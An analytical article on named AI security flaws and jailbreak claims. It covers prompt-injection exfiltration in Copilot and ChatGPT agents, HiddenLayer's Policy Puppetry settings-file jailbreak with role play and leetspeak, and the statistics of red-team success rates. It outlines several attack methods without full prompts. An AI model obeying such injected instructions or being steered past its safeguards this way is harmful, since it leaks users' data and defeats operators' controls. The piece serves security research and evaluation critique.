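CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, answers "Maybe" to the question of whether branded flaws are good or bad for security. It says that a marketing campaign doesn't make a flaw any worse, but can force the developer to give it higher priority.

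In 2020 CERT/CC tried an alternative called Vulnonym. A Twitter bot gave each new CVE number a random adjective and noun from Wiktionary, after CERT/CC had tried to exclude frightening words. The bot used a function that turns every whole number into a unique pair of whole numbers. One number can select the adjective and the other the noun, so no two flaws share a name until the words run out.

SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* lists some of the names, including Privileged Ukulele, Collected Camp and, for a serious bug in the Chrome browser, Brisk Squirt. These names aren't alarming, but they don't describe the flaw, and two unrelated words may be little easier to remember than a number. Leigh Metcalf of CERT/CC said the experiment only tested whether names are easier to remember than numbers, and expected researchers to keep choosing their own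 names, according to Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020).

After the hype over Venom, a 2015 flaw, the Christian Science Monitor reported another proposal, to follow the World Health Organization's rules for naming diseases. The organisation prefers plain descriptions because names can mislead. In 2009, for example, Egypt ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs to stop swine flu. A few AI researchers do use descriptive names. In August 2026, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) covered a technique called Cryptographic Context Injection, which keeps the attacker's instructions encrypted until they have passed the guardrails.

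### Named AI flaws of 2025 and 2026

Most vendors chose something catchier:

| Name | Publisher | Product | Public by | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| AgentFlayer | Zenity | ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and others | 6 August 2025 | none known |
| ShadowLeak | Radware | ChatGPT's Deep Research agent | 18 September 2025 | none known |
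| ForcedLeak | Noma Security | Salesforce Agentforce | 25 September 2025 | none known |
| CamoLeak | Legit Security | GitHub Copilot Chat | 8 October 2025 | none known |
| GeminiJack | Noma Security | Google's Gemini Enterprise | 10 December 2025 | none known |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Microsoft Copilot | 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 |

Four more names refer to flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Varonis published Reprompt in January 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a one-click attack that became public on 15 June. Rubrik's ChatMate followed on 6 August. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods called ReLeak.

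Several of these flaws closely resemble EchoLeak. In ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's research agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might see no trace of it on its own computers. CamoLeak used images to carry data out, as EchoLeak did. According to *EchoLeak and the Emergence of CVEs for AI*, the fix was to stop showing images altogether. This is a blunt fix, but it closes the route however the attack is worded.

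For CoSnitch, Varonis questioned Copilot about its own workings until the answers revealed how to get around its safeguards. A victim then had to click a prepared link, as WinFuture's *Microsoft Copilot verrät Hackern selbst eine eigene Schwachstelle* (2026) explains. The attack also planted instructions in Copilot's memory, which persists between conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

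Six of the 11 flaws are in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and five of those became public after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. The high count may reflect researchers' preference for famous targets with access to a lot of data, rather than weaker products. Still, the fixes evidently closed particular routes and left the underlying problem in place.

### Conference season

Black Hat and DEF CON are in early August, and RSA Conference is in the spring. If companies time their disclosures to get publicity at these events, many of the 11 flaws should have become public during a conference or in the week before it.

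The conferences and the weeks before them cover 43 of the 543 days from EchoLeak to ReLeak, or 8%. If disclosure dates were random, about one of the 11 flaws would have been disclosed on those days. Two were. Zenity presented AgentFlayer at Black Hat on 6 August 2025, and Rubrik published ChatMate on the last day of Black Hat a year later. None came out around RSA Conference. Two or more would occur by chance about one time in five, so this small sample gives little support to the idea that vendors wait for the big conferences.

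The pattern is stronger if Black Hat's December event in London also counts. GeminiJack and ReLeak both became public early that month, which would bring the total to four of 11. But adding conferences after seeing the dates will eventually produce a pattern.

Researchers can also have innocent reasons for publishing at a conference. Organisers want new attacks, so a speaker has to keep the result unpublished until the talk. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says that researchers often discover flaws in existing products while preparing a talk, and that reports increase a few months before the big conferences. This can put pressure on developers, because the speaker can't move the date of the talk.

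The disclosure dates of some well-known AI flaws seem to have depended more on fixes than on conferences. Aim waited for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak before publishing it. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, in time for Black Hat, but Radware did not publish it until September, after OpenAI had confirmed the fix.

CERT/CC gives firmer advice on another publicity technique, announcing that a flaw exists before giving any details, as Badlock's finders had done. It says "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows which feature contains a flaw can often find it.

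### Do names speed up repairs?

The usual argument for naming a vulnerability, that it gets people to install the fix, hardly applies to EchoLeak because Microsoft had repaired the service before the public heard the name. Most of the other flaws were also in services that developers could fix without customers' help. A name could still warn developers of similar products, and Gruss hoped that EchoLeak would make them "wake up".

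Evidence about ordinary software is limited and mostly concerns publicity in general. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, followed 140 CVEs at 101,201 organisations. Al Rashid, in *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, reports that about 5% of the organisations still affected fixed a typical flaw each month. At that rate, more than half would still be vulnerable after a year. Organisations fixed some flaws much faster:

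| Publicity | Rapidly fixed with it | Rapidly fixed without it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA briefing | 21 of 38 (55%) | 12 of 102 (12%) |
| Discussion on Twitter | 21 of 55 (38%) | 12 of 85 (14%) |

These differences are large, but CISA and Twitter users both pay more attention to dangerous flaws, which organisations would probably fix quickly anyway. Isolating the effect of a name would require comparing named and unnamed flaws of similar severity and exposure.

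Publicity about Heartbleed exposed other flaws in OpenSSL, but it did not get every vulnerable device patched. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) found that reports of flaws rose from about four a year before Heartbleed to about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. Only five of the 91 flaws reported in those years were in code written after Heartbleed, so most were old mistakes that nobody had looked for. Red Hat notes that a 2017 scan, three years after the disclosure, still found more than 200,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed.

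Red Hat doubts that names help and calls famous flaws "a crutch" for companies without a reliable routine for installing fixes. It reviewed the branded flaws of 2020 and thought only two deserved extra material for its customers. According to a speaker in a podcast episode summarised by Truth in IT, when a named flaw reaches the television news, executives shout and the security team drops other work without checking the risk. In companies with too few security staff, that can delay a more urgent repair. No study has measured how often this happens.

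The best argument for naming AI flaws is the more modest one that people need something to call them. Most of the flaws in the table have no known CVE number, so the name is the only label that developers, journalists and customers can all use. But a name can't replace an official record. Akto, which sells security for AI agents, dates ForcedLeak to March 2025, six months before Noma published it, and there is no official entry to check that date against.

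Even a CVE number can be a poor label. In October 2025 Microsoft published another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives it a score of 9.3 and the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", both the same as EchoLeak's. It has no widely used name, so anyone searching for the shared title would have to compare CVE numbers to tell the two apart. CISA listed no exploitation for either flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that CISA thought attackers could automate EchoLeak but not the other flaw.

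## Policy Puppetry, HiddenLayer's claim of a universal bypass

On 24 April 2025, HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, a jailbreak that it said worked on every major language model. EchoLeak and similar vulnerabilities each affected one company's product, and the developer could block the attack route. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) described a weakness shared by models from eight companies and included the full prompts.

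### A request dressed as a settings file

Many programs read their settings from a file in a format such as XML or JSON. A Policy Puppetry prompt imitates such a file. Its "settings" list which kinds of answer the model may and may not give, and they forbid refusals. HiddenLayer thinks this works because models are trained on many policy documents in this form, so they treat the text as rules. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, as long as the model recognises it as a policy.

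HiddenLayer first wrote such prompts to attack AI agents with narrow jobs, such as giving tax advice, according to *Policy Puppetry* (2025), an attendee's notes on a webinar the company held that May. In the published example, a healthcare chatbot's operator had told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed apology. The attacker used a direct prompt injection, a "policy" that banned the apology, and the chatbot wrote a treatment plan.

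The prompt needed two more tricks, both old, to get a model to break the rules it learned in training. One is role play, where the prompt calls for a scene from a television hospital drama in which a character explains the forbidden subject. The other is leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("leetspeak" becomes "l33t5p34k") and can get a request past filters that look for particular words. According to TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), Conor McCauley of HiddenLayer said the team had found the combination while working on ChatGPT 4o and was surprised that the same prompt worked on practically all other models.

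Small changes turn the prompt into a request for the model to recite its system prompt, the standing instructions set by whoever runs the model. HiddenLayer acknowledged that this version did not work on the more advanced reasoning models.

### Twenty-one models and no success rates

HiddenLayer's main evidence is a table of 21 models with "Yes" beside each. For three of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the entry adds "with minor adjustments". McCauley and colleagues don't give the number of attempts on any model, the share that succeeded, or the judge that decided whether an answer was harmful. A prompt that works once in 20 tries would get the same "Yes" as one that always works. The choice of judge matters just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of attack at 96.0% by looking for keywords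 and at 2.7% with a stricter evaluator.

The post suggests four forbidden topics, so trying each once on all 21 models would take 84 conversations. HiddenLayer shows screenshots of harmful answers from seven models. It reports no comparison with plain requests, so readers can't tell how often the models would have answered without the bypass.

The "minor adjustments" were larger than the phrase suggests. HiddenLayer wrote a different and much longer version of the request for Gemini 2.5 and for o1, with extra plot for the hospital drama, even though the technique's selling point was that an attacker wouldn't need a separate prompt for each model.

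HiddenLayer also did not report whether the harmful instructions were correct. A model can write a television script with plausible but wrong instructions, and in leetspeak, where digits stand for letters, a quantity is easy to misread. Later research gives more reason to think that a successful jailbreak produces competent answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with ten ways of prompting them, and counted the best score. But this doesn't show that any particular answer in HiddenLayer's screenshots is correct, which someone with the relevant expertise would have to check.

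HiddenLayer's evidence shows that one template, rewritten where necessary, could get many of the leading models of early 2025 to produce forbidden-looking text. It doesn't show how reliably the template worked or whether the text would have helped anyone do harm.

### Outsiders try the prompt

Because HiddenLayer had published the prompts, people began testing them at once. Users reported conflicting results in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One said the prompt failed on DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but another got V3 to recite what looked like its system prompt. Someone else said it failed on Microsoft's Copilot, which HiddenLayer had listed as vulnerable.

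One of these successes is doubtful. A user who got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to output what looked like its system prompt noticed that the text changed slightly each time. It also gave the date as January 2024, over a year before Anthropic released that model. Real instructions would be the same on every attempt, so Claude was probably making them up. HiddenLayer shows system prompts it extracted from ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 but doesn't report comparing them with the real ones.

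*Policy Puppetry Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post, reports partial success with the technique. HiddenLayer had recommended leetspeak mainly for the worst requests and the most advanced models, but the blogger also needed it for Claude 3.5. In some cases the blogger had to ask for the answer in a second encoding as well. The sample answer in the post broke off near the beginning.

The only systematic measurement comes from Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*. They tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules before answering. The researchers put 1,883 harmful requests from five standard collections into HiddenLayer's template, without changing it, and averaged the verdicts of four automatic judges:

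| Collection of requests | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| AdvBench | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| CatQA | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench | 28.5% | 28.9% |

The template did have some effect, since HarmBench requests succeeded only about 1% to 2% of the time without it. But even the HarmBench figure depends heavily on how success is judged. On the larger model, 38.5% of attempts counted as successes when judged by a search for typical refusal phrases, compared with 11% when judged by a classifier that looked for the harmful behaviour. Five people also rated a sample of 40 answers from the smaller model to JBB-Behaviors requests, and the average harm rating for Policy Puppetry was zero.

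This isn't quite a fair test of HiddenLayer's claim. Chen and colleagues used Policy Puppetry as a baseline for their own attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time, so they had little reason to improve it. HiddenLayer had also warned that the prompt might need adjusting for reasoning models. Still, the unmodified prompt, which HiddenLayer advertised as working on almost any model, usually failed on two models released less than four months later.

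It worked better on some other models. On a scale from 0 (refusal or harmless) to 100 (extremely specific and harmful), answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 40, while those from the gpt-oss models averaged between 0.5 and 12. Safety training therefore seems to make a large difference.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of Policy Puppetry on later closed models. Chen and colleagues attacked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only with their own methods. Newer models have since replaced every closed model in HiddenLayer's table, so the list of 21 is of little use to a company choosing a model today.

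### Two meanings of "universal"

McCauley and colleagues define a universal bypass as one that can extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and a transferable bypass as one that can extract particular harmful content from any model. They claim that theirs is both, but their table has a row for each model and no column for topics, so it only addresses transfer. Later in the post, they use "universal" to mean that the attack works across models and companies. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* used the word the same way, describing a universal bypass for all LLMs.

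Researchers had been using both words for years. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attached a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. A program kept changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. They optimised one string for many requests and several open models at once. The resulting string was universal, meaning it worked on requests not used in the optimisation, and transferable, meaning it also worked on closed models. They also reported success rates, which showed a difference that a table of "Yes" entries would have hidden. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time.

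By early 2025, Anthropic was using "universal" in a more demanding sense. It was testing its Constitutional Classifiers, which are guardrails against dangerous material, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test in which participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 by getting detailed answers to all ten with one technique. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none succeeded. In a public test in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

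Anthropic's definition of a universal bypass covers only one model and one class of dangerous knowledge, but it is harder to satisfy. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs useful answers to a long series of questions, and a technique that gets one paragraph from each of 21 models doesn't provide that. HiddenLayer did not report a test of this kind. Its Claude results are not evidence against Anthropic's classifiers, because the first model released with them, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, after HiddenLayer's tests.

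In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models, also claimed a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, so nobody else can measure how often it works or tell which meaning of "universal" it satisfies. HiddenLayer's post offers much weaker measurements than the work of Zou and colleagues or Anthropic, but HiddenLayer published its method, which let Chen and colleagues supply the missing numbers.

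### First, with qualifications

An early version of the post opened by calling Policy Puppetry the "first, post-instruction hierarchy, universal, and transferable prompt injection technique". The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, is a form of training that teaches a model to prioritize its system prompt over user messages and text from tools. HiddenLayer was claiming the first universal and transferable attack against models trained this way. Without that qualifier the claim would be false, because Zou and colleagues had published a universal and transferable attack almost two years earlier.

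*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) described two other techniques the day after HiddenLayer's post. The first opens with a fictional scenario and moves to another inside it. The second technique asks the model how it should not answer a question. With almost identical wording, the first worked on eight companies' services and the second on seven. CERT/CC had begun notifying developers on 6 March, seven weeks before HiddenLayer published. The close timing suggests that such weaknesses were fairly easy to find.

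Unlike Policy Puppetry, the two techniques need several messages. HiddenLayer contributed a single readable prompt that required no optimisation or access to a model's weights, so the attack needed fewer resources than the one from 2023 and was easier to adapt. However, a Hacker News commenter called it a variant of the role play people had used for more than four years.

### Press coverage and the developers' silence

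TechSpective published its article on the same day as HiddenLayer's post, and Forbes ran the same text. SecurityWeek's report followed. Tangermann called the discovery "absolutely wild" in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, published on the news site Futurism. All of these articles relied on HiddenLayer's account, and none reported its own test or a comment from a developer. HiddenLayer collected the Forbes and SecurityWeek articles in its website's newsroom.

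HiddenLayer doesn't mention reporting the technique to the developers before it published working prompts. The finders of the other two jailbreaks reported them through CERT/CC, which says that affected developers changed their services. Its notice includes a statement from only one developer, DeepSeek, which considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek added that its model had made up the "system prompt" in the report. The one from Claude 3.7 was probably made up too. No developer seems to have responded publicly to Policy Puppetry itself.

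### The remedy for sale

McCauley and colleagues conclude that models can't monitor themselves for dangerous content and that this reinforces the need for tools such as the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform. They include a screenshot of the platform detecting the attack, but don't report how many variants the platform catches or how many harmless messages it blocks. A HiddenLayer sales page repeats the argument and ends with an invitation to request a demonstration.

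The argument depends on the claim that developers can't fix the problem themselves. On its sales page, HiddenLayer calls a fix extremely difficult, because training a model to resist one trick leaves it open to the next and can make it worse at legitimate tasks. Staff at the webinar went further and said that in practice nobody could patch it. They have a point about jailbreaks as a whole, since no developer has a complete defence against them. But the gpt-oss results show that training can make a particular attack less effective, and HiddenLayer's staff accepted that companies could block specific prompts before they reached a model.

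An outside filter has similar difficulties. If it looks for text that resembles a settings file, it will stop programmers who paste in real ones, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out. HiddenLayer's staff said that tools which looked for the published format caught little beyond the published examples, and that a good detector should recognise the intent behind a message, whatever its format. The model's safety training already tries to recognise intent, so HiddenLayer needed more than a screenshot of one detection to show that its detector does this better.

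One forum user called the post "an advertorial", and another compared HiddenLayer to a glass company that pays people to break windows. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the weakness existed before HiddenLayer described it. Still, HiddenLayer's commercial interest probably explains why its language went so far beyond its evidence. The company warns that anyone with a keyboard can now have "complete control over any model", but getting a model to write a television script shows much less control than that.

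When someone at the webinar asked whether attackers were using the technique, Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief security and trust officer, said he believed they were but that companies lacked the tools to see it, according to *Policy Puppetry*. He recalled that hackers had once spent long periods inside corporate networks before anyone looked for them. Undetected attacks are possible, but the same reasoning would support buying protection against any imaginable attack.

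## First-week red-team reports on new models

HiddenLayer gave no success rates for Policy Puppetry, its claimed universal bypass. Other AI security vendors publish exact percentages, often within days of a new model's release, while it is still in the news. The percentages come from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The two measures can give very different percentages for the same model, and many reports don't make clear which one they use.

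### Three tests of DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and DeepSeek had reportedly trained it for only about $6 million. About 12 million people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within two days, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. On 31 January, Cisco, Qualys and Enkrypt AI each published a security test.

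Cisco's testers came from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought the year before, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in the HarmBench collection. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request and succeeded on all 50.

Qualys, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities in companies' systems, tested a DeepSeek model with TotalAI, its newly launched product for testing AI models. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) describes 885 attacks of 18 known types, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules. The model failed 58% of the 885 attacks.

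Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) rated R1 as 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. The full version, *Red Teaming Report* (2025), reports that 45% of tests succeeded. Enkrypt AI hid harmful requests inside stories and also repeatedly adjusted prompts based on the model's replies.

| | Cisco | Qualys | Enkrypt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "DeepSeek R1", size not stated | Distilled version with 8 billion parameters | "DeepSeek-R1", size not stated |
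| Prompts | 50 requests from HarmBench | 885 jailbreak attacks | Not stated |
| Attempts per request | Not stated | Not stated; each attack counts separately | Not stated |
| Judge | Automatic detection of refusals, checked by people | A language model, at least for a separate set of questions | Not stated |
| Comparison models | o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | None | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
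| Headline number | 100% | 58% | 45%, or 11 times o1's rate |

The list of Cisco's comparison models comes partly from SecurityWeek.

Qualys tested a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that was trained on R1's answers. R1 itself, the model in the headlines, has 671 billion. The failures could come from Llama, from the distillation or from behavior the model learned from R1. Qualys named the version in its post, but the title only mentions "DeepSeek". Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also attacked a distilled model and wrote that it had "no reason to believe" the web version would respond differently. It might, because the web version may be a much larger model and DeepSeek can filter what goes in and out of its own service.

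The companies also counted successes differently. Cisco counted a request as a success if its program found any jailbreak for it, while Qualys counted every attack separately. Suppose a tester makes 50 harmful requests in 18 ways each, and 58% of these 900 attacks succeed, spread evenly over the requests. Every request has then almost certainly succeeded at least once, so the tester could truthfully report a success rate of 58% by Qualys's method or 100% by Cisco's.

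Results for the same model differ widely between tests. Enkrypt AI found R1 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o and 11 times as vulnerable as o1, which implies rates of about 18% for GPT-4o and 4% for o1. In Cisco's test, GPT-4o scored 86%, according to a reader comment, and o1-preview scored 26%, according to Fortune (2025), which made R1 about four times as vulnerable as o1-preview.

A ratio with a small denominator is also unstable. If Enkrypt AI had sent 100 prompts, o1 would have failed about four of them. With R1's failures unchanged, the ratio would have been 15 if o1 had failed three and 7.5 if it had failed six. Without the number of prompts, readers can't tell how much the reported ratio of 11 could vary.

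The press dropped the qualifications. TechRadar's headline called DeepSeek 11 times more dangerous than "other AI chatbots", although the comparison was only with o1. The article also said that cybercriminals were 11 times more likely to exploit it, but Enkrypt AI's figure for insecure code was 4.5 times o1's rate. Enkrypt AI encouraged such coverage with its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025), which opened with the reported loss of $1 trillion on stock markets and called the company's product the world's leading AI security and compliance platform.

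Cisco also went beyond its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". According to Futurism, attacks in the same test succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, and neither that model nor GPT-4o was known for cheap training. A commenter on Cisco's post suggested that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety, a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well.

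### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when a difference between two success rates means that one model is safer or one attack is better. It argues that comparisons of jailbreaks often make the same mistake as comparing the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year survival rate on an old one. If the rates are 65% and 40%, the difference doesn't show that the new drug is better, because the two numbers measure different things.

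In their framework, a success rate is an estimate of a probability, and that probability depends on a threat model with three parts:

- what counts as a success
- which harmful requests the attacker might make
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can access and which tools they have

The tester also has to choose how to combine several attempts at the same request. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing and each test estimates its own probability accurately, even if the tests differ. For instance, a test of a chatbot in Canada needs different prompts in English and French to measure the same thing.

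#### How many tries

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success each time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65%

If each try of an attack on a model independently has a 10% chance of success, one vendor could report a success rate of 10%, while another could report 65% for the same attack, the chance of at least one success in ten tries. With 50 tries, that chance would be over 99%. The rate per try matters for a customer service bot that an angry customer might provoke once, while the rate over many tries matters if a patient attacker needs to succeed only once.

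Chouldechova and colleagues found a mixture of the two in a well-known 2023 comparison on Llama 2. The comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for the attack by Zou and colleagues, which adds a string of gibberish to a request. Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. It generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older attack generated only one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

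To test how much the settings mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests on two sizes of Llama 2, collecting 49 answers to each request under each setting. One important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On the larger model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose steeply with temperature.

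Chance explains why a higher temperature can raise the success rate over many tries without changing the rate for a single try. If a model at a low temperature always answers two of ten requests and always refuses the other eight, the success rate is 20% after either one try or 49. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance, one try still succeeds 20% of the time, but practically every request succeeds within 49 tries because the model no longer always refuses any of them.

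Another experiment tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2, with about 50 tries per request, but had tried the plain requests only once. The plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries at a high temperature, 83% succeeded, a higher rate than most of the jailbreaks had reached. They used a different judge from the original study, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Models also tend to ramble at such temperatures, and an automatic judge may mistake some of that text for harmful answers. Still, a fair comparison would give the plain requests as many tries as the jailbreaks.

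None of the three R1 reports tests the same questions with and without a jailbreak. Qualys came closest. It also asked 891 questions without a jailbreak, and the model failed 61% of them, slightly more than it failed under attack. But these were different questions, on topics such as legal information and factual errors, so the results can't show whether the jailbreaks helped.

Cisco set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so asking again with the same prompt would be of little use. But its program could still try many different prompts for the same request. The test cost less than $50. If that covered all six models, the budget was about 17 cents per request for each model, enough for several attempts but hardly for hundreds. A commenter asked for a detailed procedure so that others could reproduce the results, but Cisco only promises in the post to follow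 up with more on the method.

#### How many requests

A perfect score also looks more certain than it is. If Cisco's program could really break R1 on 93% of all such requests, it would still succeed on 50 out of 50 about 2.7% of the time:

0.93^50 = 0.027

Statisticians usually reject a possible true rate only if it would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time, so 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 93%. That rate would be little better for DeepSeek, but the uncertainty matters for the comparison with Llama, whose 96% means 48 out of 50. If the two models were equally weak and two attacks happened to fail, both failures would be on Llama's side about one time in four, so Cisco's results don't show that R1 was worse than Llama 3.1. They do show that R1 was worse than o1-preview, which complied with 13 of 50 requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which complied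 with 18 (36%), according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

Cisco also broke its results down by type of harm. HarmBench has seven types, so each of those figures rests on about seven requests.

#### Requests that aren't harmful

A jailbreak's success rate means little if the model was right to answer. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that supposedly violated the usage policies of AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's rules.

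Enkrypt AI's report has similar problems, judging by its published examples. Its example of insecure code is a request for a program that stays in memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique in the DOS era that early viruses also used. Its example from the test on chemical, biological and similar threats is a question about how mustard gas damages DNA, which a biochemistry class might cover. R1's answer to a request for a blog post on terrorist recruitment opens by offering insights to counteract the recruiters. Enkrypt AI doesn't say which of these answers its judge counted as failures, but it uses all three examples to illustrate R1's weaknesses.

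#### How good the judge is

Suppose an attack really succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also wrongly flags 10% of failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 real successes, of which the judge catches 45, and 950 failures, of which it flags 95. It therefore reports 140 successes:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14, or 14%

The reported rate is almost three times the true one, and about two thirds of the "successes" are false alarms. Safe models suffer most from this, because nearly all of their answers are opportunities for a false alarm. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can undo the damage by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

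(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

To find those error rates, people have to score a sample of each model's answers by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time and a judge that scores 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it estimates a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

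Such differences occur in practice. The researchers cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so the two judges disagreed about which model was safer.

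All the researchers work for Microsoft, whose AI products are a frequent target of such reports, but their argument is mostly arithmetic that anyone can check. They apply it only to reports that compare rates, because red teaming meant just to show that a failure is possible doesn't need a percentage.

### Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2

Quick red-team tests of new models became routine after DeepSeek's R1. In the summer of 2025, security companies announced jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within days of their releases. SPLX, a vendor of attack tests then called SplxAI, did the same that July with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It gave the model a security score of 1.55% and concluded that it wasn't ready for safe deployment. The post also told readers to order a red-team test.

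SPLX tested DeepSeek-V3.1 without a system prompt, with a short one modelled on those that financial software companies use, and with a longer one that SPLX's own tool had strengthened. The tests with prompts are useful because few companies put a model in front of customers with no instructions, so a score for the bare model alone may exaggerate the risk these companies face.

The comparison also advertises SPLX's tool, which improves a prompt by learning from earlier red-team findings. If the final test uses the same kinds of attack, a better score may only show that the prompt has been tuned to resist that test. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks tested on the requests that testers used to develop them from attacks tested on new requests.

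FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, also tested GPT-5's safeguards before the model's release, working with OpenAI. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that these safeguards were better than those of earlier models such as o3 at preventing help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and that its findings led OpenAI to make fixes. A vendor that tests a model on launch day without the developer's cooperation can warn customers, but any flaws it finds are already in a publicly available model.

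### Cisco's tests of 2026

By 2026 Cisco was running much larger tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that develop over a conversation. The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Conley and Chang sent 30,090 single messages and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked in a different order for each type of attack.

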